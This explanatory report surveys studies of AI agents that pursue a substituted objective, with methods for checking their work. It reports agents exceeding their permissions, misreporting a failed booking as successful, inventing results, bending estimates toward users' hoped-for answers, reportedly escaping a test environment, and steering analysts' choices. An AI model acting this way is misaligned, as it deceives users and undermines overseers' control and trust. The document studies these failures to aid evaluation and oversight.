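Permissions can enforce limits that the user forgot to state. An agent that drafts a report from sales records needs to read those records but not change them. Some tools have labels such as "read-only" or "destructive", but *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that these labels are advisory in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. A limit will hold when the agent makes a mistake only if the account or the operating system enforces it.

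Shared systems justify the tightest permissions. In the study by Ji and colleagues, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% of runs on tasks such as closing issues, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring. None of the three agent studies varied the permissions, so they don't show how much less work agents would complete with tighter ones. An agent that turns out to need access it lacks will have to stop until someone grants it.

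Confirmation works only if the user reads the request. According to Ji and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Many of those actions were probably fine, but a person who has approved 50 harmless actions may not read the next prompt closely. Prompts stay rare if the agent asks only before it deletes, publishes or sends something. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that shows the recovery steps before the user approves an action. For the project folder, a useful prompt would be "Delete 60 GB of raw data? I found no backup, so this can't be undone."

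Requiring confirmation delays an agent's work when nobody is available to give it. An agent that runs overnight could finish everything reversible and leave a list of proposed deletions for someone to approve in the morning.

The harness affects how often an agent asks the user questions. Agents running Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues conjecture that Codex gives the agent an explicit way to ask the user, and they recommend choosing a harness that does.

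However, the extra questions did not make that model safer. In Codex, it overstepped about as often as in OpenCode and completed fewer tasks safely. Haiku 4.5 also asked more in Claude Code than in OpenCode, but it did slightly better on both measures in Claude Code. The study counted a run that ended in a question as no action, so it doesn't show how much work the agents would have completed after an answer. Asking also helps little if the user never looks at the questions.

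### Could a Genie coefficient measure the problem?

Schneier and Raghavan propose a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what a user asked an AI system to do and what it did. They distinguish two kinds of genie. A "Dionysus" does the wrong thing by reading the request too literally, like an agent that stops spam calls by changing the user's phone number. A "golem" does the right thing but harms others in the process, like an agent that buys a concert ticket by posing as millions of buyers. Both count as failures because a reasonable person would not have understood the request that way.

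The proposed evaluation would test agents in an isolated copy of a real system, with tempting shortcuts and some tasks that nobody could complete honestly. It would also run the same model in several harnesses to find out which limits work. Scores would reflect an agent's worst behaviour, the harm each failure could cause, and how much useful work the agent did. Without the measure of useful work, an agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything or asking endless questions.

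Schneier and Raghavan don't give a formula. A simple version might be:

G = (1/N) Σ_i h_i · v_i

N is the number of tasks, v_i is 1 if a reasonable person would reject how the agent handled task i and 0 otherwise, and h_i is the harm.

Researchers can already measure something close to v in particular kinds of work. Ji and colleagues used fixed rules to identify wrong targets and excessive changes in software operations. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) used similar rules for 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Eleven models took unauthorised actions in 15.2% of 2,211 runs overall, and in 38.8% of the runs on ambiguous tasks. Models that completed similar shares of the tasks had rates that differed by a factor of 4.7. This suggests that an agent can overstep less without getting less done, and that a benchmark can detect the difference.

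Fixed rules still depend on someone's view of what is reasonable. In the study by Shayegani and colleagues, three of the researchers independently judged 48 runs and mostly agreed on whether the agent had pursued its goal blindly. Their agreement score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they were on the team that designed the tasks, so outsiders might disagree more.

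The harm weights are harder to settle. Suppose that in 100 tasks, agent X invites one extra person to each of ten meetings, and agent Y deletes one production database. If every failure counts as 1, X scores 0.10 and Y scores 0.01, so Y looks ten times better. If the deleted database counts as 1,000, Y scores 10 and looks 100 times worse than X.

A test that tempts agents to misbehave can also be dangerous. One reader of Schneier and Raghavan's essay doubted that a walled-off copy would stay walled off, and cited OpenAI's admission that week that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another reader pointed out that agents may soon be able to tell when someone is testing them, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of how they behave at work.

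Despite these problems, a company could still run a more limited version. It could use copies of its own routine tasks, give the agent no access to outside systems, and weight each mistake by what it would cost. The score wouldn't be comparable with another company's, but it could help the company choose between two agents or decide whether a new permission setting was worth the lost work.

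## Checking finished work for a substituted objective

The working code, readable report and high score that usually come with an agent's finished model don't show that the agent worked towards what the user wanted. Code can run without errors whatever objective it serves, and the score is high partly because the agent chose the metric and then kept the work that did best on it. Model A from the customer example would have clean code and an accuracy of 95%.

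A sound report is also weak evidence that the agent pursued the intended objective. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents opposing beliefs about four disputed research questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents often reached opposite conclusions from the same data. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of their 160 reports (86%), and it passed reports from the two sides at similar rates. The researchers also had each of 40 analyses reviewed by three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field, and a majority found no major error in 31 of them (78%). The reviewers could tell whether an analysis was reasonable, but not why the agent had preferred it to other reasonable ones.

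The following checks look for a substituted objective more directly:

1. Read what the tool computed, not its summary.
2. Score the result, and the alternatives the tool rejected, on several metrics.
3. Repeat the task with the metric stated, and compare.
4. Repeat it with different hints about the answer you hope for.
5. Ask for a list of the choices the tool made, and verify it.

### Reading what the tool computed

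In a long program, the most useful lines to read are those that define the outcome, drop records, calculate the score and choose between versions. In the customer example, one line would select the model with the highest accuracy. The user should also look for the rule that turns the numbers into a conclusion.

That rule can change the conclusion even if the numbers stay much the same. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. They then repeated the experiment but told the agents to try several defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in two of its 20 original runs and in 18 of the 20 new ones. The share of its estimates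 that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be chance.

Claude Code mostly did this by not committing to a rule. In the original runs, ten of its 20 conclusions quoted a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the new instruction, only two did. Twelve of the new plans contained no explicit criterion, and at least ten of those runs claimed support. Codex changed much less, from three supportive conclusions to five. Readers can therefore learn little from a written conclusion about the estimates behind it, although this was not silent substitution, because the instruction openly asked for a favourable result.

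Sometimes the reported numbers don't come from the data. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), some agents wrote confident reports with invented results, and others repeated published findings they remembered from training. Rerunning the code and comparing its output with the report would catch many such cases.

Reading the code also guards against explanations that don't match it, like those in the child-welfare task. It shows which metric the tool used, but the user still has to know which one they wanted.

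### Scoring the alternatives

Suppose the tool in the customer example built all three models and delivered Model A, which is the best of them only on accuracy. The choice therefore reveals that the tool pursued accuracy, whatever its report claims. This is only an illustration with invented numbers, but the reasoning applies more widely. If a is the delivered work and u(a, M) is its score on metric M, the choice is consistent with these metrics:

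{M : u(a, M) ≥ u(a′, M) for every rejected alternative a′}

For Model A, accuracy is the only one of the three metrics in this set.

The result is less clear if the tool delivers Model B, because B has both the highest value and the highest F1, a standard metric that combines recall with precision (the share of flagged customers who leave). F1 is 0.47 for B, 0.27 for C and 0 for A. The user can test which of the two the tool optimized for by changing the dollar figures. If reaching a leaver saves $300, C has the highest value but B still has the highest F1, so a tool that still delivers B is probably not optimizing for value.

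This check needs alternatives to compare, so it helps to ask the tool in advance to save the versions it rejects. The tool may still have designed them all to maximise accuracy, in which case the best option for the firm may not be among them.

Researchers use a related method, multiverse analysis, to test how much a conclusion depends on unspecified choices. They run many reasonable combinations of choices and compare the results. This shows whether a different objective would have changed the answer, but it doesn't identify the objective a tool pursued.

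In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked, among other things, how trading volume had changed. The typical agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while the typical agent that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. That choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. Dollar volume also depends on the share price, so both answers can be correct. Someone who asked about "volume" and received only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

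### How to read a specification curve

A specification is one complete set of analytical choices, and a specification curve plots the result of every specification in a multiverse. The small, invented example in the table below shows how last year's phone calls changed the percentage of customers who left, using two definitions of leaving and two follow-up periods.

| | Analysis 1 | Analysis 2 | Analysis 3 | Analysis 4 |
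|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in departures (percentage points) | −6 | −5 | +1 | +2 |
| 95% confidence interval | −9 to −3 | −9 to −1 | −3 to +5 | −2 to +6 |
| Leaving means closing the account | × | × | | |
| Leaving means buying nothing | | | × | × |
| Follow-up of 90 days | × | | × | |
| Follow-up of 180 days | | × | | × |

The top of the curve shows the estimates from lowest to highest, each with its confidence interval. A reader should first check whether the estimates fall on both sides of zero and how many of the intervals exclude zero. Here, two analyses find that the calls reduced departures and two find no clear effect.

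The rows underneath mark the choices behind each estimate. If the marks for one option cluster at one end, that choice affects the answer. In this example, the marks for the two definitions of leaving fall at opposite ends, while those for the follow-up periods are mixed. The firm therefore needs to decide what it means by "leave", but it can use either follow-up period.

Miao and colleagues drew a real curve from 4,392 analyses of the immigration question, all of which had passed their AI review. The estimates ranged from negative to positive, with 71% negative. Of the agents' choices, how to measure immigration mattered most. Allowing for the other choices, using the number of immigrants already in a country multiplied the odds of a positive conclusion by 0.11, while using the number of new arrivals multiplied them by 5.3. A request that mentioned only "immigration" would leave the choice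 of measure open.

The 71% is not the probability that the true effect is negative. Agents may produce many near-copies of a popular analysis, and an analysis that no agent thinks of doesn't appear on the curve.

Miao and colleagues also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data. If T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from them and t₀ is the reported result, then:

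m = 2 · min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

If 20 out of 1,000 analyses gave a result at least as high as the tool's, m would be 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. A low m suggests that someone may have selected an extreme result. Miao and colleagues calculated m for the human teams' analyses and found that 13.5% were below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had reported typical analyses. The agent runs needed for the comparison cost about $100.

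A high m-value does not show that the tool pursued the right objective. If most agents maximise accuracy by default, a model that maximises accuracy will look typical.

Gao and Xiao developed a more systematic method after their experiment with the 150 agents. One agent lists the possible choices in a study, and another rates each option and removes invalid ones before anyone sees a result. A third runs selected combinations of the remaining options, and a fourth checks the code. They applied this method to ten published studies, for $28 to $96 each. In one, the published conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the paper's definition of the outcome but only 2% of those that used an alternative. The published papers mostly didn't mention the choices that could overturn their conclusions, so human analysts also leave important choices unstated.

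For a single piece of work, three or four metrics may be enough. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that a large or poorly justified set of alternatives can overwhelm readers and hide real effects, and that researchers could use AI to produce many results and report the one they like. To avoid such selective reporting, the user can write down the metrics before seeing any scores.

### Repeating the task with the metric stated

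The third check is to give the tool the same request and data in a new conversation, adding only the metric. The user should compare the decisions the two versions would lead to, such as which customers the firm would phone, because scores on different metrics aren't comparable.

One run of each version isn't enough, since a tool's output may vary between runs for other reasons. Suppose the firm runs each version five times, and the tool returns Model A four times when no metric is stated and never when value is stated as the metric. A difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 5% of the time, so stating the metric probably changed the result.

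How much a stated metric reduces disagreement depends on the question. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, naming a measure would have removed nearly all the disagreement about volume, but not about market efficiency. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. For market efficiency, the range was 2.43 points for all agents, and grouping them by their most influential choice still left ranges of 1.45 to 2.73 points.

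Bertran and colleagues ran four language models almost 5,000 times on three datasets. They told every agent which quantity to estimate, but independent runs often differed on whether the data supported the hypothesis. For a question about television news and political views, the estimates ranged from negative to positive even among runs that an AI auditor had approved. So if a tool's answer changes after the user names the metric, some other choice may be responsible.

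More detailed instructions can help. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's documented method for studying bias among football referees, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

Alizadeh and colleagues report more reassuring results for agents' estimates. Without steering, two of 20 Claude Code runs and three of 20 Codex runs supported the immigration hypothesis, a rate similar to that of human teams (eight of 72). On the four outcomes at the centre of the original debate, the spread of estimates differed significantly in only one of the eight comparisons between an agent and a sample of human teams. However, both agents differed from people on a scale that combined several outcomes.

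These results don't necessarily conflict. The human teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so an agent's runs can resemble them as a group while disagreeing with each other. Most of the confidence intervals in this task also included zero, which made it easy to agree on "not supported". The study is good evidence that the agents' answers to this question weren't very different from the experts', but it doesn't show that a single run is reliable.

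Repeating the task without stating the metric is a weaker check because the runs may agree only because they share a default, as with sampling before work begins. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated change by fitting the same kind of straight-line trend, although their instructions may have encouraged this. In the human study that Gao and Xiao used as a model for their experiment, 58% of teams used an approach that no agent tried.

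Another company's model may have different defaults. Of 35 Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A user who wants to find hidden choices may therefore learn more from one run of a different model than from several more runs of the same one.

It is also best not to show the tool earlier results. In a second stage, Gao and Xiao gave each agent written feedback from AI reviewers. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure, their estimates did not move closer together. The agents then saw the five top-rated reports. On the volume question, 87% of those using dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for these switches and concluded that the agents were imitating the reports.

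### Changing the hints

A tool may also work towards the answer the user seems to want. To test this, the user can keep the data, question and metric the same and change only the hint about which answer they want. The firm could ask the tool in three separate conversations whether phone calls keep customers, first with no hint, then saying it hopes to show that they do, and then saying it hopes to show that they don't. If the estimate follows the hint, something other than the data is affecting it.

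Allen and Peterson (2026) tested 14 models this way in *Intelligence Without Integrity*. They created price data for 50 hospitals, some of which had merged, so they knew the correct answer. Mergers raised prices in three departments and had no effect in the other three, for an average rise of 4.17% by the end of the period. A sound analysis that averaged over the whole period would find about 2%. The neutral request was to "determine the effect". The others began with "I want to show that hospitals raise prices post merger" or its opposite.

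They measured how far each model gave way to the negative wording like this:

compliance = (μ_N − μ_P) / μ_N

Here μ_N is the model's average estimate with the neutral wording and μ_P is its average with the negative wording. If a model's average estimate fell from 2% to 0.5%, its compliance would be 0.75. The models that were most accurate with the neutral wording often complied the most. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no effect.

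The prompt "use the attached dataset to show this effect" could reasonably be read as a request to argue a case. Allen and Peterson reply that a tool may adapt its presentation to the user's goal, but the estimate should stay the same. The trade-off between accuracy and stability is less certain than the shifts, because it is based on 14 models and the compliance ratio becomes erratic when a model's neutral estimate is close to zero. The trade-off is still a reason to run this check on the most capable tools as well as on weaker ones.

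Other studies disagree about how much a hint alone can affect results. Bertran and colleagues varied the persona that the prompt told the agent to adopt. When the persona was told to search hard for support, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when it was told that the hypothesis was implausible. Excluding the runs that the AI auditor rejected narrowed this gap but didn't remove it. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

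On the immigration question, Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents the belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. The average estimate hardly changed, from −0.008 to −0.007. Miao and colleagues also gave agents only a belief and used data from the same survey programme, but the estimates from their two groups of agents differed by 0.020. The gap between human researchers with opposing views was 0.028.

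The length of the agents' search and the results the researchers counted may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Miao and colleagues' agents each fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. The two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round, diverged as they searched, and diverged further when they chose what to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models that each run produced, so a biased final choice would have had less effect on their figure. The language models and prompts also differed, so this is at most a partial explanation. But it suggests that hints matter most when an agent tries many versions and reports only the one it chooses.

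Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes. The two groups still differed by 0.008. A user can run the same kind of test by shuffling the outcome column and repeating the task several times. If the tool keeps finding the hoped-for effect in shuffled data, the effect must come from the tool's own choices.

Passing these tests doesn't mean the objective was right. A tool that always maximises accuracy would deliver Model A whatever the firm said it hoped to find.

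### Verifying a list of choices

The user can ask the tool directly what it decided, for example:

> List every choice you made that could have changed the result, including the metric, the data you left out and any cut-offs. For each one, show me the line of code and name a reasonable alternative.

The list may be wrong or incomplete, so the user should check it against the code. They can pick a few items and see whether the code does what the tool claims, then pick a few important lines of code and see whether the list mentions them.

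*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) defines a "silent decision" as a choice that appears in the code but not in the write-up. In its system, language models label each line of code as part of a decision or not, and match the decisions to sentences in the report. A decision with no match is silent. The system refers uncertain cases to a person.

They build the list from the code because a checklist written in advance can miss important choices. About a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered from their agents' work did not fit the categories prepared beforehand.

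Even a careful written account can leave out choices that affect the result. Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 72 published estimates from an earlier study of immigration. With the original code, Codex and Claude Code both succeeded. With the methods and results but no code, Codex matched 39.4% of the estimates exactly and Claude Code matched less than 1%. Four decisions about how to prepare the survey data appeared in neither the earlier paper nor its supplement. An agent's choices on those decisions could change the number of respondents in an analysis by up to about 1,000.

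Checking the code line by line won't reveal a factor that the tool left out. If the tool left out the cost of phoning customers, for example, that cost won't appear anywhere in the code. The user has to start from what they care about and check where it enters the calculation.

### When another AI does the checking

Users who don't have time for these checks may ask a second model to judge the work. That model also needs a measure of success, and if the user doesn't provide one, it may supply its own. It might give a high score to a confident, fluent account of the work even if the work failed.

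*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to book a flight. The booking system returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer it had "successfully booked" the trip. A judge using general-purpose criteria passed the run.

They compared that judge with one whose criteria came from examples of runs that had really succeeded or failed. The new criteria told the judge to look for evidence in the record, such as whether the tools had returned errors. Both judges used the same small language model, with 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the false-pass rate:

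false-pass rate = failed runs that the judge passed / all failed runs

| | General criteria | Criteria from real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service: failed runs passed | 9 of 52 (17.3%) | 6 of 52 (11.5%) |
| Customer service: successful runs passed | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Online shopping: failed runs passed | 23 of 47 (48.9%) | 22 of 47 (46.8%) |

Quinn and colleagues describe the improvement in customer service as passing failures "roughly half as often", but a drop from nine runs to six is a reduction of one third. The judges' overall accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, and in the shopping task the difference was a single run. The three customer service cases are consistent with the general judge rewarding confident language, but they are too few to establish it.

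The false-pass rate also makes the judges look more useful than they were. The general judge passed 11 customer service runs, and nine of them had failed. The improved judge passed eight, and six had failed. A user who relied on a pass from either would usually have accepted failed work. Accuracy is misleading too, since a judge that marked every run as failed would have been right 84% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for these two. This is the same flaw that makes Model A look good. A larger model might judge much better, but a user can measure its false-pass rate the same way, by testing it on past work whose outcome they already know.

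AI reviewers can do better when given a narrower task. In Gao and Xiao's tests on ten published studies, the reviewing agent had the raw data, the code and a definition of each choice that the code was supposed to implement. It found five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, the real effect had contaminated a placebo test, which is meant to look for an effect where none should exist.

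A user can give the judge the intended objective, the code and its raw output, but not the agent's own summary. Asking "Which line chose the final model, and what did it maximise?" is better than asking "Is this a good model?", because the user can check the answer in the code and the judge isn't left to decide what "good" means.

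## How people come to adopt the tool's metric

People check a tool's work by comparing it with what they wanted. The comparison helps only if their objective hasn't changed while they worked with the tool. If the tool makes a good case for its metric, the user may come to prefer that metric, and the finished work will then look right to them.

### A randomised trial with professional analysts

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how often experts let an agent settle such choices. They recruited 50 people who practise causal inference, the use of data to estimate what effect one thing has on another. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code on synthetic data from an invented farming cooperative that had offered its members a subsidised advisory service. Each analyst had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and recommend either extending it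 to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

To reach a recommendation, the analysts had to make four choices, each with two defensible options. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) explains that the options for the outcome measure were crop yield per hectare and yield per dollar of operating costs. Such a choice can decide the recommendation. If the service raises a farm's yield by 6% and its operating costs by 5%, yield per hectare rises by 6%, which is above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1% (1.06 / 1.05 ≈ 1.0095), which is below it.

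For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the analyst, to make the best honest case for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the data clearly contradicted it. The comparison is between analysts whose agents favoured opposite options on the same question, so if the agents had no influence, analysts would choose the option their agent favoured about half the time.

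The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the rate for each choice:

| Choice | Analysts who took the agent's option |
|---|---|
| Outcome measure | 92% |
| How to weight the data | 90% |
| How to compare farms | 82% |
| Which farms the estimate covers | 81% |

The outcome measure is the closest of the four to what this report calls a metric, and analysts followed the agent most often on it. Zhang and Coston cite that figure as a reason to find out whether models choose sensible targets.

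A fifth coin flip decided which final recommendation the agent favoured, and this had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% when it favoured the opposite. In the main statistical model, the effect was 17 percentage points, with p = 0.069. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian account of the study, points out that this is a one-sided test, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. By this stage the analysts had an estimate and the board's threshold, which left less room for argument.

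But the estimate depended on the earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned positions on the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An agent could therefore affect the conclusion without arguing for it.

### Whether the analysts noticed

None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its positions. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't lost track of the work. But 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced the others. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the study, reports that analysts who always took the agent's side were just as confident as the rest.

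When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The other 85% may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked to justify a choice usually give their reasons and may not think to add where they heard them. But a manager who read only those justifications would rarely learn that the agent had a part in the decision.

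Experts can also misjudge what influences them when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years' experience, but the listed prices swayed their valuations as much as they swayed undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

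### What reduced the effect

Experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how often analysts followed the agent. With only 50 people, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Analysts who had already stated a preference seem to have been swayed a little less by the agent. They switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. After statistical adjustment, the agent's position made a difference of 53 percentage points for these analysts, compared with 72 points across all the choices. The smaller figure rests on at most about 46 of the 200 decisions, because the agent had stated its view first in 77% of them. The analysts also weren't randomly assigned to speak first, and those who did may have had firmer views to begin with.

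In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, which gave the agent little to respond to. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

### How far the result applies

The instructions made the agent argue for one side more firmly than it otherwise might have, so 86% is probably too high for everyday work. The study also covered only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. A specialist in farm economics might have had stronger views about how to measure productivity.

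Ordinary use may be worse than the study in one respect. The study assigned the agent's positions by coin flip, which sent different analysts in different directions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned positions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. With two options for each choice, an agent choosing at random would produce any particular combination about 3% of the time. An agent's usual default would send most analysts the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

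Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarizes a study of the company's own product, Claude Code. The main result does little to promote the product, which makes it easier to believe. The researchers also registered their analysis plan publicly, but only after the first 17 participants had started.

Other figures are more favorable to the agent but deserve more caution. Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those with the agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors, compared with three of the 50. But Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, notes that these 11 had chosen to work without the agent and were less experienced on average, so they are not a proper control group. The agent may well have prevented mistakes, and an analyst who gave it up to stay independent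 might lose that benefit.

### Choosing for a group

A user can also hand over a choice about whose wishes count most. Suppose three friends ask a tool to pick a restaurant. They give each option a rating from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| Italian | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Burgers | 9 | 3 | 5 | 17 | 3 |

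If the tool picks the option with the highest total, they eat Thai food and Chloe has a bad evening. If it picks the option that is best for whoever likes it least, they eat Italian and nobody is delighted. With r_i(a) as person i's rating of option a, the two rules are:

a_total = argmax_a Σ_i r_i(a)

a_worst-off = argmax_a min_i r_i(a)

The right rule depends on how the friends want to treat each other, which the ratings don't measure. They might accept a poor evening for Chloe if she chose last time.

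*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested how language models handle this with two people and five options. Some ratings were synthetic, and others came from real users of a film-rating site. The main test used 1,200 sets of ratings for which the two rules gave different answers. When the request didn't mention how to combine the ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol committed to an option without asking first in 93.3% of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 96.1% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 97.9%.

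The models could apply either rule perfectly when told which one to use, so they didn't lack the skill. In another version, users told the models not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices. Only one of 3,600 responses then committed to an option. Nearly all the others explained what the different approaches would lead to and asked which one the users wanted.

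When users told the models to choose a reasonable approach, all three always picked one of the two rules, but they differed in how often they picked each. The friends' evening could therefore depend on which company's model they used. They may not learn which rule it followed by asking for an explanation. Du cites earlier work in which models' explanations did not clearly match their group recommendations.

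If a tool tells the three friends that Thai is "the best choice for the group", they may take "best" to mean the highest total without realising that it could mean something else. Du didn't test how people respond to these recommendations.

### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for a more lasting change. Someone whose values are rich, and perhaps hard to put into words, enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and the simpler version takes over in their reasoning. A person might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about the step count, even on days when rest would do them more good. An academic might begin by wanting to understand something and end up choosing projects for their likely citations.

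Nguyen objects partly because the person has let someone else decide what matters to them. Institutions design metrics so that many people can collect and compare them, and a metric that works for everyone is unlikely to fit one person's life closely. Games also give players a simple goal, but players can normally drop it when the game ends.

Under Goodhart's law, the measure stops tracking the goal, but the person still has the goal and can be disappointed by the result. In value capture, the person's goal changes to match the measure. Suppose the firm's tool reports accuracy every month and the manager gets used to reading it. After a year, the manager might be pleased by a rise from 91% to 93% and no longer ask how much money the calls saved.

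At that point the intended and default objectives would be the same, so there would be no silent substitution left to detect. Even Neth's advice to pursue a proxy until things start to get worse would fail, because the manager would be judging "worse" by the proxy.

### Capture or reasonable deference

Following the agent in the Anthropic study could be sensible, since both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. Accepting a sound argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy, as TecnoAndroid's article says. People also often defer to colleagues. An analyst with an hour to finish and no strong view on yield per hectare may reasonably take a well-argued suggestion and spend the time elsewhere.

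Some evidence suggests something closer to capture. In the few decisions where an analyst began by stating a preference and the agent opposed it, the analyst gave it up more often than not. Most analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments afterwards, and about half regarded the recommendation as mainly their own. If the outcome of a coin flip can feel like an analyst's own considered view, that sense of ownership is poor evidence that the analyst thought the recommendation through.

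The study shows that the agent's position caused most of these choices, but it can't show value capture, which would require the metric to stay with the analysts and displace something they valued. The study lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary cooperative's productivity, which the analysts had no personal reason to care about. Its finding is better described as deference that the analysts' own accounts mostly didn't reveal. This deference could be an early step towards capture, or it could end with the task.

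Several experiments could separate the two readings:

- Researchers could give the agent weak arguments in some sessions and strong ones in others. Analysts who defer for good reasons should follow the weak arguments much less often.
- They could reveal halfway through that the cooperative is short of cash. Someone who had merely accepted a reasonable suggestion should then reconsider yield per hectare, since costs now matter more.
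- They could give the same people a similar task a month later without the tool. Capture predicts that they would use the agent's measure again without considering another, even where it suited the new task badly.
- They could replace the agent with a human colleague who also argues for a randomly chosen option. If analysts followed the colleague just as often, the result would say more about collaboration than about AI.

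TecnoAndroid describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro on how people respond to bad advice from AI. The 3,132 participants answered difficult questions and could always answer "I don't know". When they saw deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI, they gave that answer far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly.

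This weakens the assumption that people follow AI suggestions only when the suggestions are good. But someone who doesn't know an answer has little to check a suggestion against, while the analysts were choosing between sound options in their own profession.

Records of ordinary conversations are unlikely to show how often people adopt a tool's metric. Anthropic and outside researchers searched 1.5 million anonymised chats with Claude for signs that it had compromised people's independent judgement. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that they found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about one chat in 1,300 and of distorted actions in about one in 6,000. But a chat in which an analyst agrees to measure yield per hectare would look like normal cooperation, so a search like this would probably miss it.

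### Keeping the judgement independent

The simplest precaution is to write down the metric before opening the tool, with a sentence on why it matters. For the customer model, the note might be: "We want to save as much money as possible after paying for the calls. I would change this only if we had fewer callers than I think." Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated, so a note probably won't stop people changing their minds. But it lets them see afterwards that they did, and check whether they learned something or just heard a good case for one side. No study described here randomly assigned people to write their metric down first, so the evidence for this step is indirect.

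The user can also ask for alternatives without a recommendation, for example:

> List the measures we could reasonably use to judge this model. For each, give the best argument for it and say which model it would favour. Don't recommend one, because I will choose.

Herdağdelen and colleagues similarly suggest designing agents to present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. Du's experiment shows that models will leave a choice to users who explicitly reserve it. Neither study tested whether people then choose more independently. The order of the options, or a better-written argument for one of them, could still sway people.

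For an important decision, a second person can choose the metric without seeing the tool's proposal. They shouldn't consult the same tool either. Suppose two analysts would each be equally likely to choose either of two measures on their own. They would agree half the time. If both used an agent with the same default and each followed it 92% of the time, they would agree in about 85% of cases:

0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853

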